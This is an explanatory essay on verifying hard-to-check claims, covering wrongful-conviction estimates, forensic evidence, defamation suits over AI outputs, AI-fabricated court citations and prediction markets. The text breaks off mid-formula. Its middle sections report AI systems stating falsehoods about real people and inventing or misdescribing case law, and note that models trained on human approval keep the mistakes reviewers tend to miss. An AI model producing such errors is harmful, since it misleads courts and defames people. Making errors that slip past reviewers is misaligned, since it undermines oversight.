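Nobody has a list of the innocent people in prison. In 2006, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American convictions at 0.027%, a figure obtained by dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. This method counts every undiscovered wrongful conviction as correct. About 95% of felony convictions follow a guilty plea, so no jury hears the evidence, and hardly anyone reviews most of these cases afterward.

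In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) chose to study people sentenced to death, whose cases lawyers and judges keep re-examining for as long as an execution is possible. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and proceedings that began before the end of 2004 exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. This figure is lower than the true rate of false conviction, partly because many of these people had been on death row for only a year or two. Also, 36% had been moved to an ordinary prison sentence, usually life, after which the search for mistakes mostly stops. People who had left death row were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still on it.

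Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial, and they deal with it by survival analysis, which Gross and colleagues borrowed. At each point after conviction, the method looks only at the people still on death row. If n of them remain and d leave through exoneration, the chance of staying unexonerated through that point is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of no exoneration over the whole period, so the cumulative rate of exoneration is

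1 − (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)(1 − d₃/n₃) …

After 21.4 years, the rate reached 4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

The method assumes that prisoners who left death row by other routes would have been exonerated as often as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt this. They think executed prisoners were less likely to be innocent and resentenced prisoners more likely, because judges and governors tend to spare people whose guilt they doubt. If the executed had no chance of exoneration and the resentenced had twice the average chance, the estimate becomes 4.4%. If neither group had any chance, it falls to 2.2%, but that assumption seems to greatly understate how many of the resentenced were innocent.

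Two other assumptions bias the estimate in opposite directions. The study treats everyone still on death row after 21.4 years as guilty, which makes the estimate too low if some were innocent. It also treats every exonerated person as innocent, and if 10% of them were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. Because exoneration is itself an official decision, the study measures how often the legal system reverses itself under heavy scrutiny and uses this as a stand-in for the truth, though no better one is obvious.

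The 4.1% is the false share of accepted claims, in the terms of the earlier examples. It doesn't measure how many guilty people juries acquit, and it doesn't apply to other crimes, where investigators and courts behave differently. Few other institutions re-examine their verdicts as thoroughly as courts re-examine death sentences, and the 4.1% allows a rough estimate of how many wrongful ones the courts had found. Gross told the Death Penalty Information Center, which tracks American capital cases, that courts had sentenced nearly 8,500 people to death since 1973 and exonerated 138. At a rate of 4.1%, about 350 were innocent, so the courts had found roughly 40% of them.

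Corrections also take a long time. The National Registry of Exonerations, which collects American cases, counted 147 exonerations for 2024. The people exonerated had lost an average of 13.5 years to imprisonment, according to MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025). The registry's next annual report counted 97 for 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013 (quoted in Smith Forensic, 2026). That number will rise as the registry learns of more cases, and a fall in exonerations could mean fewer mistakes or less effort to find them.

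Some of these mistakes would have been easy to prevent by waiting for the results of a cheap and accurate test. In Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before laboratory results showed that the substances were not illegal drugs. Over four years, courts there cleared nearly 140 defendants of drug possession.

### When the experts are wrong

*Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that false or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 29% of American exonerations, compared with 65% for perjury or false accusation. For 2025, the registry puts the forensic share at 40%. One of the people exonerated that year was Subramanyam Vedam, who spent more than 40 years in prison for murder. His lawyers had found mistakes in a state expert's analysis of the victim's bullet wounds, as well as evidence that undermined a key witness.

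Sometimes the whole method is wrong, not just one expert's use of it. From the 1960s, FBI examiners compared the trace elements in bullets from crime scenes with those in suspects' bullets. If the amounts of antimony, copper and a few other elements matched, the examiners testified that the bullets came from the same source, and some said the same box. Courts accepted this for about four decades. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council reported in *Forensic Analysis: Weighing Bullet Lead Evidence* that the chemical measurements were sound but the conclusion did not follow from them. One batch of molten lead could produce from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, so people with no connection to the crime could own matching ones. The FBI stopped the tests in 2005, after using them in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s.

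Cross-examination should have exposed this much sooner, but few defendants could afford a metallurgist, and hardly anyone outside the FBI did this kind of analysis. William Tobin, a metallurgist who helped discredit the method, had worked at the FBI and took up the question after retiring. Judges also tend to admit a method because other judges have admitted it, so hundreds of trials were not hundreds of independent checks.

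American federal judges are supposed to keep unreliable expert evidence away from juries. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, they have considered whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. A 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the evidence more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

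These are good questions, but many judges have trouble answering them. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state judges and found that only about 5% showed a clear understanding of what makes a theory testable, and only about 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) ran something close to a planted-error test. They gave Florida judges a description of an expert's study, and some versions included a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaw made no significant difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence. Both studies are over twenty years old, and judges may have improved since.

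Courts also seem to screen experts more strictly for some parties than for others. In *The (Near) Irrelevance of Daubert to Criminal Justice* (2005), the defence lawyer Peter Neufeld reported that the government won all but six of 67 federal appeals over prosecution experts. Some of those experts were no doubt reliable, but bullet-lead examiners were still testifying at the time.

Like raters, jurors who hear an expert have to judge a technical claim mainly by how it sounds. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions* describes experiments in which mock jurors had to choose between a confession and DNA evidence that contradicted it. They mostly relied on the DNA, but the share of guilty verdicts rose significantly when the prosecution offered a theory that explained the DNA away.

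If a company relied in court on an AI model's claim about a membrane coating, a judge following *Daubert* would rightly want to know how often the model is wrong about such things. For superhuman claims, though, nobody might have the ground truth needed to calculate that error rate.

### Rulings on what AI models have said

Several people and companies have sued AI developers for defamation. Besides proving that a statement was false, they must show that it reached someone else and, depending on the place and the claim, that it caused harm and that the developer was at fault. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A developer can therefore win even if the statement was false.

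| Case | Stage | Result | Did the court decide whether the statement was false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia, May 2025) | Summary judgment | OpenAI won | No, it decided on other grounds |
| Surgeons v. Google (Frankfurt, September 2025) | Dismissed | Google won | Yes, it found the summary "ultimately not false" |
| Publishers v. Google (Munich, 2026) | Temporary injunction | Publishers won | Yes, provisionally |
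| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware, July 2026) | Motion to dismiss | Case continues | No, it left this until after discovery |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | No known ruling on the merits | Unknown | No known decision |

A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, who hosts American radio programmes about gun rights, of embezzlement. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the journalist knew within 90 minutes that this was invented. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, gives three independent reasons why Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users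 about errors. Walters also had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and conceded that the summary had caused no actual damage.

OpenAI won even though the sentence about Walters was false. Oddly, the first reason for the ruling means that it becomes harder to defame anyone with a model's output as people better understand that the model invents things.

A Munich court found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had made false claims about two German publishers, and it ordered Google to stop spreading them. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that users who searched for either publisher with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, got a summary linking the company to dubious business practices. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the court treated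 the summary as Google's own statement and considered a disclaimer insufficient. The finding could still change, because German courts grant temporary orders like this one on a lower standard of proof than a full trial requires, and Google said it would appeal.

PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* describes the earlier Frankfurt case, in which a court ruled against a group of plastic surgeons because the AI summary they objected to was not false when read as a whole.

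In Delaware, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck listed 22 outputs in which Google's AI tools allegedly accused him of offences such as sexual assault and shooting a man in the leg. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware plaintiff has to show only that success is possible, not that it is probable, and Adams accepted the allegations as true only to apply that test. Google does not contend that the outputs are true, and the parties have so far argued about who saw them, whether Google acted with malice and whether Starbuck suffered any damage.

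Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the AI tools themselves. He alleges that their outputs included admissions that they had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a deliberate bias against people whom Google's executives disagree with. Google called the first admission unreliable because most of the complaint is about how often the same AI makes things up. Claims Journal reports that Adams would not rule out, before discovery, that the AI could review its own programming. The user count may well be invented, since a chatbot does not normally have access to a company's usage records. No rater could check it, but Google presumably has records that would help, and Starbuck's lawyers can ask for them in discovery.

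Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over a claim that is easier to check. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Google's AI told users the state's attorney general had sued the company over hidden fees. Court records would show whether the attorney general had filed such a suit.

People could check all of these claims. Starbuck knows whether he has shot anyone, and the publishers know how they sell subscriptions. Each case also had a claimant with a reputation to protect. An AI report that gets the lifetime of a membrane coating wrong defames nobody, and the error will reach a court only if someone loses enough money to sue. Even then, a verdict may take years. Starbuck first complained to Google in December 2023, and more than two and a half years later the court had decided only that the case could go ahead.

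### Invented cases in court filings

Judges have much more experience with AI errors in court filings. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. It held 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026 (Vaquill, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

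Invented cases are easy to catch because real ones are on record. The Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. The opposing side also has a reason to check. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the borrower's lawyer cited six cases that did not exist, and the opposing lawyer noticed. The borrower's lawyer then defended them with more invented cases, and the appeal papers ended up with 23 fake citations.

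Looking up a citation does not reveal whether the case supports the point. Hicks notes that checking this takes a careful read, and that spotting a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute. Charlotin's entries suggest that courts often skip the careful read unless something has already made them suspicious. Of 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, one of them about a judge's own use of AI, 47 involved fabricated material. Sixteen involved a misrepresented source, and 15 of those also involved fabricated material. AI models probably misrepresent cases without also inventing one more often than these entries indicate, which suggests that courts rarely notice when they do.

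This makes the recent fall in cases hard to interpret. Robert reports that the database recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. But in February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If models have stopped inventing cases and started misdescribing real ones, courts will catch fewer errors even if the total number has not fallen. Bowkis and colleagues predicted the same pattern for models trained on human approval, whose remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

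The database can't settle this, because it contains only what courts noticed and wrote about. Its coverage also depends on which courts publish their decisions. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is more accessible there, and about two thirds of the cases in October were American. Someone could estimate the catch rate for invented cases by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings and counting how many of the fakes the court had mentioned. For misdescribed cases, lawyers would have to read each source and might not agree on what it says.

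A fake citation does not show that the argument it supports is wrong, either. In *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite citing invented cases because they are right on the merits.

A court that suspects a problem in a brief may not investigate its full extent. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a man representing himself but did not establish whether the brief contained anything invented. Charlotin's own citation-checking software identified at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations in it.

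## Prediction markets

Traders in a prediction market make money when they are right about a claim and lose it when they are wrong, whereas judges and peer reviewers earn the same whether or not their verdicts turn out to be right. This gives people who know something about the claim a reason to trade on it, and everyone else a reason to stay out.

### From a bet to a probability

The usual contract pays one dollar if a stated claim proves true and nothing if it proves false. Suppose it costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true. The trader expects each contract to pay 70 cents on average and so gains by buying, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the probability at 50% expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles where these pressures balance, and people usually read it as a probability. On the evening of the 2024 US presidential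 election, for example, contracts traded near 62 cents, which a news report would typically describe as a 62% chance.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, cites a 2006 result by Charles Manski to warn that a market price need not equal the traders' average belief. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Sixty of them think a claim is 65% likely and forty think it is 5% likely, so the average belief is 41%. At a price of 60 cents, the sixty optimists spend $6,000 on 10,000 contracts. The others bet against the claim at 40 cents per contract, and their $4,000 also buys 10,000. The market balances at 60%, well above the average belief, because the price depends on how much money is on each side.

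Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, match traders with each other. This works badly for obscure questions, because somebody who knows the answer may find nobody to bet against. Research markets often use an automated trader instead, which follows a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. It always offers a price, and it pays each trader for improving the forecast. A trader who moves the market's probability from p to q gains

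b · log₂(q / p) if the claim proves true, and
b · log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it proves false,

where a negative gain is a loss and b determines how much it costs to move the price. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, used this rule with b = 100 for the first markets in SCORE, the replication programme, and gave each trader 100 points.

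With these settings, suppose the market starts at 50% and a trader believes the probability is 70%. To move the price to 70%, the trader buys about 122 contracts, which cost 73.7 points together and pay one point each if the claim is true. The trader gains 48.5 points if the claim is true and loses 73.7 if it is false. By the trader's estimate, the expected profit is 0.7 × 48.5 − 0.3 × 73.7, or 11.9 points. Stopping at 60% would reduce it to 8.8, and moving the price to 80% would reduce it to 7.8. The trader therefore does best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

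The market's operator pays the traders' gains. If one trader moves the price from 50% to 70%, a second moves it to 80%, and the claim is true, their gains total 67.8 points, the same as if one trader had made the whole move. The total cannot exceed 100 points, the payment for moving the price from 50% to 100%. An AI developer could therefore buy forecasts about a model's claims at a known maximum cost, even on subjects hardly anyone cares about.

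### Turning an AI claim into a question

Traders can't bet on the claim that a membrane coating loses most of its effect within a year of field use, because they would never agree on who had won. Someone has to rewrite it, perhaps as "Will a named laboratory report by 31 December 2028 that filters with this coating lost more than half of their extra filtering capacity after 12 months in a named river?" The new version covers only one test in one river, rather than the coating in general, and the contract pays out on the laboratory's reported result even if that result is wrong.

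The deadline also changes what the price means, a problem that *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examines on Polymarket. If the coating claim is 90% likely to be true but the laboratory has only an even chance of finishing on time, the contract is worth about 45 cents. A reader who took that price as the probability that the claim is true would wrongly conclude that it was doubtful. The market could refund everyone if no result appeared, but the price would then apply only to claims that somebody manages to test.

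Simple-sounding questions can have the same problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a top human forecaster put the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040 at 5% to 10%, depending on how the question's ambiguous wording was read. An AI forecaster put it at 7% and noted that the United States does not routinely track colds across the population, so people might be unable to tell whether the rate had halved.

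SCORE avoided writing separate rules for each claim by asking whether each one would replicate, but a claim can replicate without being true. SCORE also planned to test only about 5% of the roughly 3,000 claims in its forecasting rounds, and an ordinary market cannot pay anyone for being right about a claim that is never tested. If the trader in the example got their stake back on every untested claim, their expected profit would fall from 11.9 points to 0.6, which may not justify an hour of reading.

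### Forecasting which studies replicate

Replication forecasts are the best evidence on how markets handle scientific claims. SCORE collected human forecasts through a market called Replication Markets and a structured group discussion called repliCATS. The Center for Open Science reports that the market correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of replications and the discussion groups 76%, each on its best-performing measure. Choosing the best measure inflates both figures somewhat, but guessing would have been right only about half the time, since about half of SCORE's claims replicated. If the market's two kinds of mistake were equally common, a favourable forecast would multiply the odds that a claim replicates by 0.78 / 0.22, or about 3.5. The weak check in the first section, which resembled a typical peer reviewer, multiplied the odds by only 1.36.

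A smaller study had less success. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets in 2019 and 2020 on whether well-known findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate when students at the University of Hong Kong repeated the experiments. Each trader received $50 to bet with. The average price implied that 70% of the results would replicate, but only 16 of the 28 (57%) did. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 18 times, compared with 16 for predicting success every time.

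The same researchers cite a pooled analysis of earlier replication markets, which found a correlation of 0.58 and correct predictions for 73% of studies. Those markets also overestimated the replication rate, by 14 percentage points. Traders were therefore too trusting of published research in the earlier markets, and they seem to have been in the newer set too, though its 28 studies are too few to establish this. A developer who filtered AI claims by such prices would accept too many false ones unless they adjusted the prices downwards.

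People predicted the overall replication rate much better than they predicted the results for individual claims. Before SCORE's traders saw any of the claims, Gordon and colleagues asked what share would replicate. The market estimate was 47%, the average survey estimate was 49%, and the observed rate was 49%. The traders probably knew the results of previous replication projects, which were similar. It seems to be harder to keep a base rate in mind when reading a persuasive paper.

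It's also unclear how much the betting itself contributes. Chandrashekar's team asked participants for their probabilities before the market opened, and averaging these also gave 18 correct predictions out of 28, although the correlation was only 0.26. In the pooled data, the survey's correlation was 0.56, almost as high as the market's 0.58. Sorting the pooled studies only by whether the original p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect) was below 0.005 still gave a correlation of 0.46. Results below that threshold replicated 74% of the time, and weaker ones 28% of the time. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets can complement replications but not replace them.

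### What 70 cents means

The large exchanges provide far more data, though hardly any of it is about science. Le analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 to measure their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For each subject and time before closing, Le fitted the equation

logit(P) = a + b · logit(p),

where p is the price, P is the actual frequency with which such contracts paid out, and logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x). Here b is a measured slope, unrelated to the b in the scoring rule. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. The table uses Le's slopes for Kalshi to convert a price of 70 cents into a probability, leaving out a.

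| Subject | Under 1 hour before closing | 1 to 2 days | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |

Sports and cryptocurrency prices were fairly accurate close to the event. Political prices on both Polymarket and Kalshi were too close to 50% at almost every time horizon. The average gap between the price and how often the predicted outcome occurred was 11.7 percentage points in politics and at most 2.2 in every other subject. Weather traders were overconfident in the last hours before markets closed.

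These numbers are less exact than they look, because thousands of political trades may depend on the same election. After allowing for this, Le found that about half of the variation in the slopes could be noise. The political result has some independent support from *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which examined returns on cheap and expensive Polymarket contracts. In politics and cryptocurrency, unlikely outcomes were overpriced and likely ones underpriced, but sports did not fit the pattern. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that one calibration curve for a whole exchange can hide opposite errors in different subjects. A good overall record on elections and football would therefore be weak evidence about the accuracy of prices for claims in chemistry.

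Calibration also isn't enough to make a market informative. Of the Kalshi contracts Le studied, 38% paid out, so a market that priced every contract at 38 cents would have been perfectly calibrated without showing which ones were more likely to pay out.

Many markets are also very small. The median Kalshi market had 47 trades, while the largest 0.15% of trades accounted for about 15% of all contracts traded. Few traders seem to be interested in science. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a test set of 1,189 Kalshi questions, of which ten are on science and technology and two on health. A price for the membrane coating might come from a handful of people guessing, and the price alone would not show how many people traded or how informed they were.

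### Who decides what happened

A market also needs a resolution, a decision about what happened, before it can pay its traders. On Kalshi, the company's staff check the sources named in the contract, and a committee handles unclear cases. Polymarket relies on an outside system called UMA. Anyone proposing an outcome deposits a bond, which CoinDesk (2025) put at $750, and others then have a limited time to object. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final. A first objection usually restarts the process, and a second sends the question to a vote among owners of UMA's cryptocurrency, where larger holders get more votes.

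Objections are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or 1%. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that 54% of 3,323 votes ended with a ruling that the proposal came too early. Most disputes are therefore fairly harmless. But the low dispute rate doesn't show that the other 99% of proposals were right, since people are unlikely to check an answer unless they have money on it.

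In March 2025, a vote settled a prediction market incorrectly. Traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Ukraine had not agreed to one, but the price of "yes" rose from 9 cents to $1 between 24 and 25 March, and the voters approved "yes". Many users suspected that someone with a large holding of UMA tokens had swung the vote. Anyone who bought at 9 cents and then secured that result would have multiplied their money by about eleven.

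UMA penalises voters on the losing side. *SoK* (2025) points out that this rewards voting with the expected majority, even when it is wrong. The truth is usually the obvious answer to agree on, but if large holders visibly back a false answer, an honest voter may do better by joining them. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of votes.

Voters can also have money on the questions they decide. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct stake in the outcome, a conflict for which courts remove judges. The problem has grown with the market. Outlook Money reports that 230 contracts went through UMA's dispute process in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

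The other famous dispute of 2025, over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July, would not have been settled by better voters. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that traders bet more than $200 million on it. The Ukrainian president then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people disagreed about whether this was a suit. The voters decided it was not. Everyone could see the clothes, so more evidence would not have helped. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) reported a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" end to hostilities.

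A contract can also end in dispute when an event becomes known only after the deadline. Liu and colleagues mention a bet on whether Strategy, which owns a lot of Bitcoin, would sell some by the end of May 2026. The company sold some before the deadline but announced the sale afterwards, and traders sued Polymarket over the "no" ruling. Contracts on AI claims would produce many such disputes, because evidence about a scientific claim often appears long after the facts it concerns.

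Clearer questions would help with some of this, but it's hard to know in advance which questions are unclear. Wen, Zhou and Huang gave AI models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in a dispute, and asked them to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time. Polymarket issues clarifications after trading has begun, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 of them. These may prevent disputes, but they also change the terms of bets people have already made.

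Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review, which anyone could trigger by depositing a bond if they thought a vote was wrong. Voters who had backed the wrong answer would lose money to the traders they had harmed. This might have worked for the mineral deal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't work where the question has no single right answer. It also requires reviewers whom everyone trusts, and for a superhuman claim those reviewers would face the original problem.

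### Changing the price, or the outcome

A developer that wanted a model's claim to look true could try to push up its price in the market. With the scoring rule and settings above, a trader who pushes a false claim from 50% to 90% loses 232 points, and whoever pushes it back to 50% gains them. Distorting the price therefore increases the reward for correcting it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises older research that mostly supports this reasoning. In laboratory markets, other traders expected manipulation and allowed for it, and the documented attempts in real markets moved prices only briefly. But somebody has to know that the price is wrong. If nobody can check a claim, traders cannot safely bet against the manipulator.

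Dai and colleagues themselves studied a more direct method, changing the event itself. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. A trader who had bet on a rise could buy Bitcoin just before the five minutes ended to push its price up. After the launch, net trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period, and part of the price movement reversed shortly afterwards.

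The researchers classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. Normally, a side that the market considered at least 90% likely to win lost only 1% of the time. When last-second trading went against such a side in one of these periods, it lost 34% of the time. The researchers used profits to identify 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. This method doesn't prove what the account holders intended, but the accounts only broke even in the other periods.

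In August 2026, Polymarket began using an average price instead of the price at one instant. From 14 August, the average covered 60 seconds. The pattern largely disappeared. The same method had identified 921 accounts in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the 79 days after the change.

A market on a scientific claim is similarly vulnerable to the laboratory that tests the claim. A researcher who had bet on the outcome could drop a few inconvenient measurements without the traders knowing. Chandrashekar's team barred everyone involved in the replications from trading. This rule would be difficult to enforce in a public market, because people can trade through accounts that aren't in their names.

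Such a researcher could also trade on the results before publication without altering them. Basis Desk's *Polymarket Probes Suspicious Election Poll Bets* (2026) reports that a user made more than $77,000 on large bets placed an hour before the release of a *New York Times*/Siena poll, and that Polymarket opened an investigation. Such insider trading makes the price more accurate. Somebody who only wants to know whether an AI claim is true might welcome bets from the developer's staff, who may know that the model made the claim up. But the other traders would keep losing to them and might eventually leave.

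### When the traders are AI

AI models now forecast about as well as the best people. According to Astral Codex Ten, humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting tournament, and a system from the company Preseen came third. The blog estimated in July that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for its professional forecasters. Models were gaining 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would match the professionals around the end of the year. AI forecasts are also much cheaper. An AI made the forecast about colds in five minutes for $8, whereas a team of top human forecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

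Preseen's founder told the blogger that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but could not repeat this because it had already taken the easy money. A trader makes that kind of money by finding wrong prices, and the trader's bets move those prices closer to the right ones. Cheap AI forecasters could therefore solve much of the problem of thin trading by carefully studying questions that no person would bother with.

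If AI traders set the price, it would no longer be a human opinion, but it might still be a useful outside check because an AI trader that backs a false claim loses money just as a person would. This depends on the outcome coming from an independent source, such as a laboratory or an official record. Until the outcome is known, the price reflects what the AI traders believe, and they may believe a false claim for the same reasons that another model made it. Kota measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three models from different companies, similar to the correlations that weaken panels of AI judges.

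In one test, three AI models used web search results to decide how Kalshi's questions had turned out. A weighted vote of their answers was correct on 83% of the questions. When all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. This implies that they were right on only about 71% of the rest. Letting the models debate first lowered overall accuracy to about 76%, because confident models talked others out of correct answers. Kota suggests letting AI settle the easy questions and sending the others to people. If AI models made the claim, set the price and decided the outcome, all from the same web pages, a shared mistake could pass through every stage without costing anyone money.

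AI forecasters also have a weaker record on scientific claims than on news. SCORE tried three automated ways of predicting replication, including a market with only bot traders, and the Center for Open Science reports that none was consistently effective. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared markets of human traders, AI traders and a mix of both. Human markets did best in psychology, and mixed markets had the lowest error in sociology and political science, but the comparison covered only a few claims in each field.

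The Center for Open Science has since run a public competition for newer systems. It scored them by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a system that always answers 50% gets 0.25. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat 0.25. In the second, all fifteen did, and 78% of their highest-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of their lowest-rated claims. In the third, eight of fifteen teams beat 0.25 with their best model. The human markets on 28 studies scored 0.22, though on different claims.

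The third round covered only 41 claims, which came from research on health behaviour, while the earlier claims came from SCORE. The competitors had seen replication rates of 52% and 55% in the first two rounds, but the rate fell to 46% in the third. They may have struggled partly because they expected too many studies to replicate, as the human traders had.

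## Paying for honest answers when the outcome is never known

A prediction market can pay its traders only after someone establishes what happened, and for many claims nobody ever does. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the effects of a policy as one example. A government that lowers a speed limit never finds out how many people would have died under the old limit. The claim about the membrane coating may also go unresolved if no laboratory thinks it is worth a year of measurements.

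Ordinary scoring can still work if there is some chance of a test. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that people forecasting whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to be honest about all of them as long as researchers might repeat any one of them. If there is no chance of a test, the organiser can only compare people's reports with each other. Peer prediction does this by paying for each report according to how it relates to other people's reports. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes that try to reward honesty under these conditions.

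### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game designed to label pictures cheaply for AI research. Two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. But as Lehmann explains, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

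Raters paid for agreeing with each other would have the same problem. Suppose a specialist is 95% sure that an AI model's claim is false but expects 80% of the other raters to accept it. If matching another rater's answer pays one dollar, accepting the claim earns 80 cents on average and objecting earns 20. The specialist loses more by objecting when the false claim is more persuasive.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to fix this with a second question. Each person answers and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the raters predict on average that 10% of them will object to a claim, and 30% do. An objection earns ln(0.30 / 0.10), or 1.10, while an acceptance earns ln(0.70 / 0.90), or −0.25, even though most people accepted the claim. The reasoning is that people who have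 noticed a flaw expect more objections than people who haven't. The people who missed it bring the average prediction down, so objections are more common than predicted.

The original version needs a large group, and hardly anyone understands it. Most experimenters have told people that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining why. This seems to work. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people with no real money at stake said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those who had also received the assurance said 47%, close to the 44% that people donated when the money was real. But the assurance would work equally well if nobody ever calculated a score. It would be of little use in training an AI model, because training changes the model according to the rewards it actually gets.

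### Scoring early forecasters against the last one

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that settles itself. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with whatever else they know, and reports a probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone before them gets

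r · ln(q / p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

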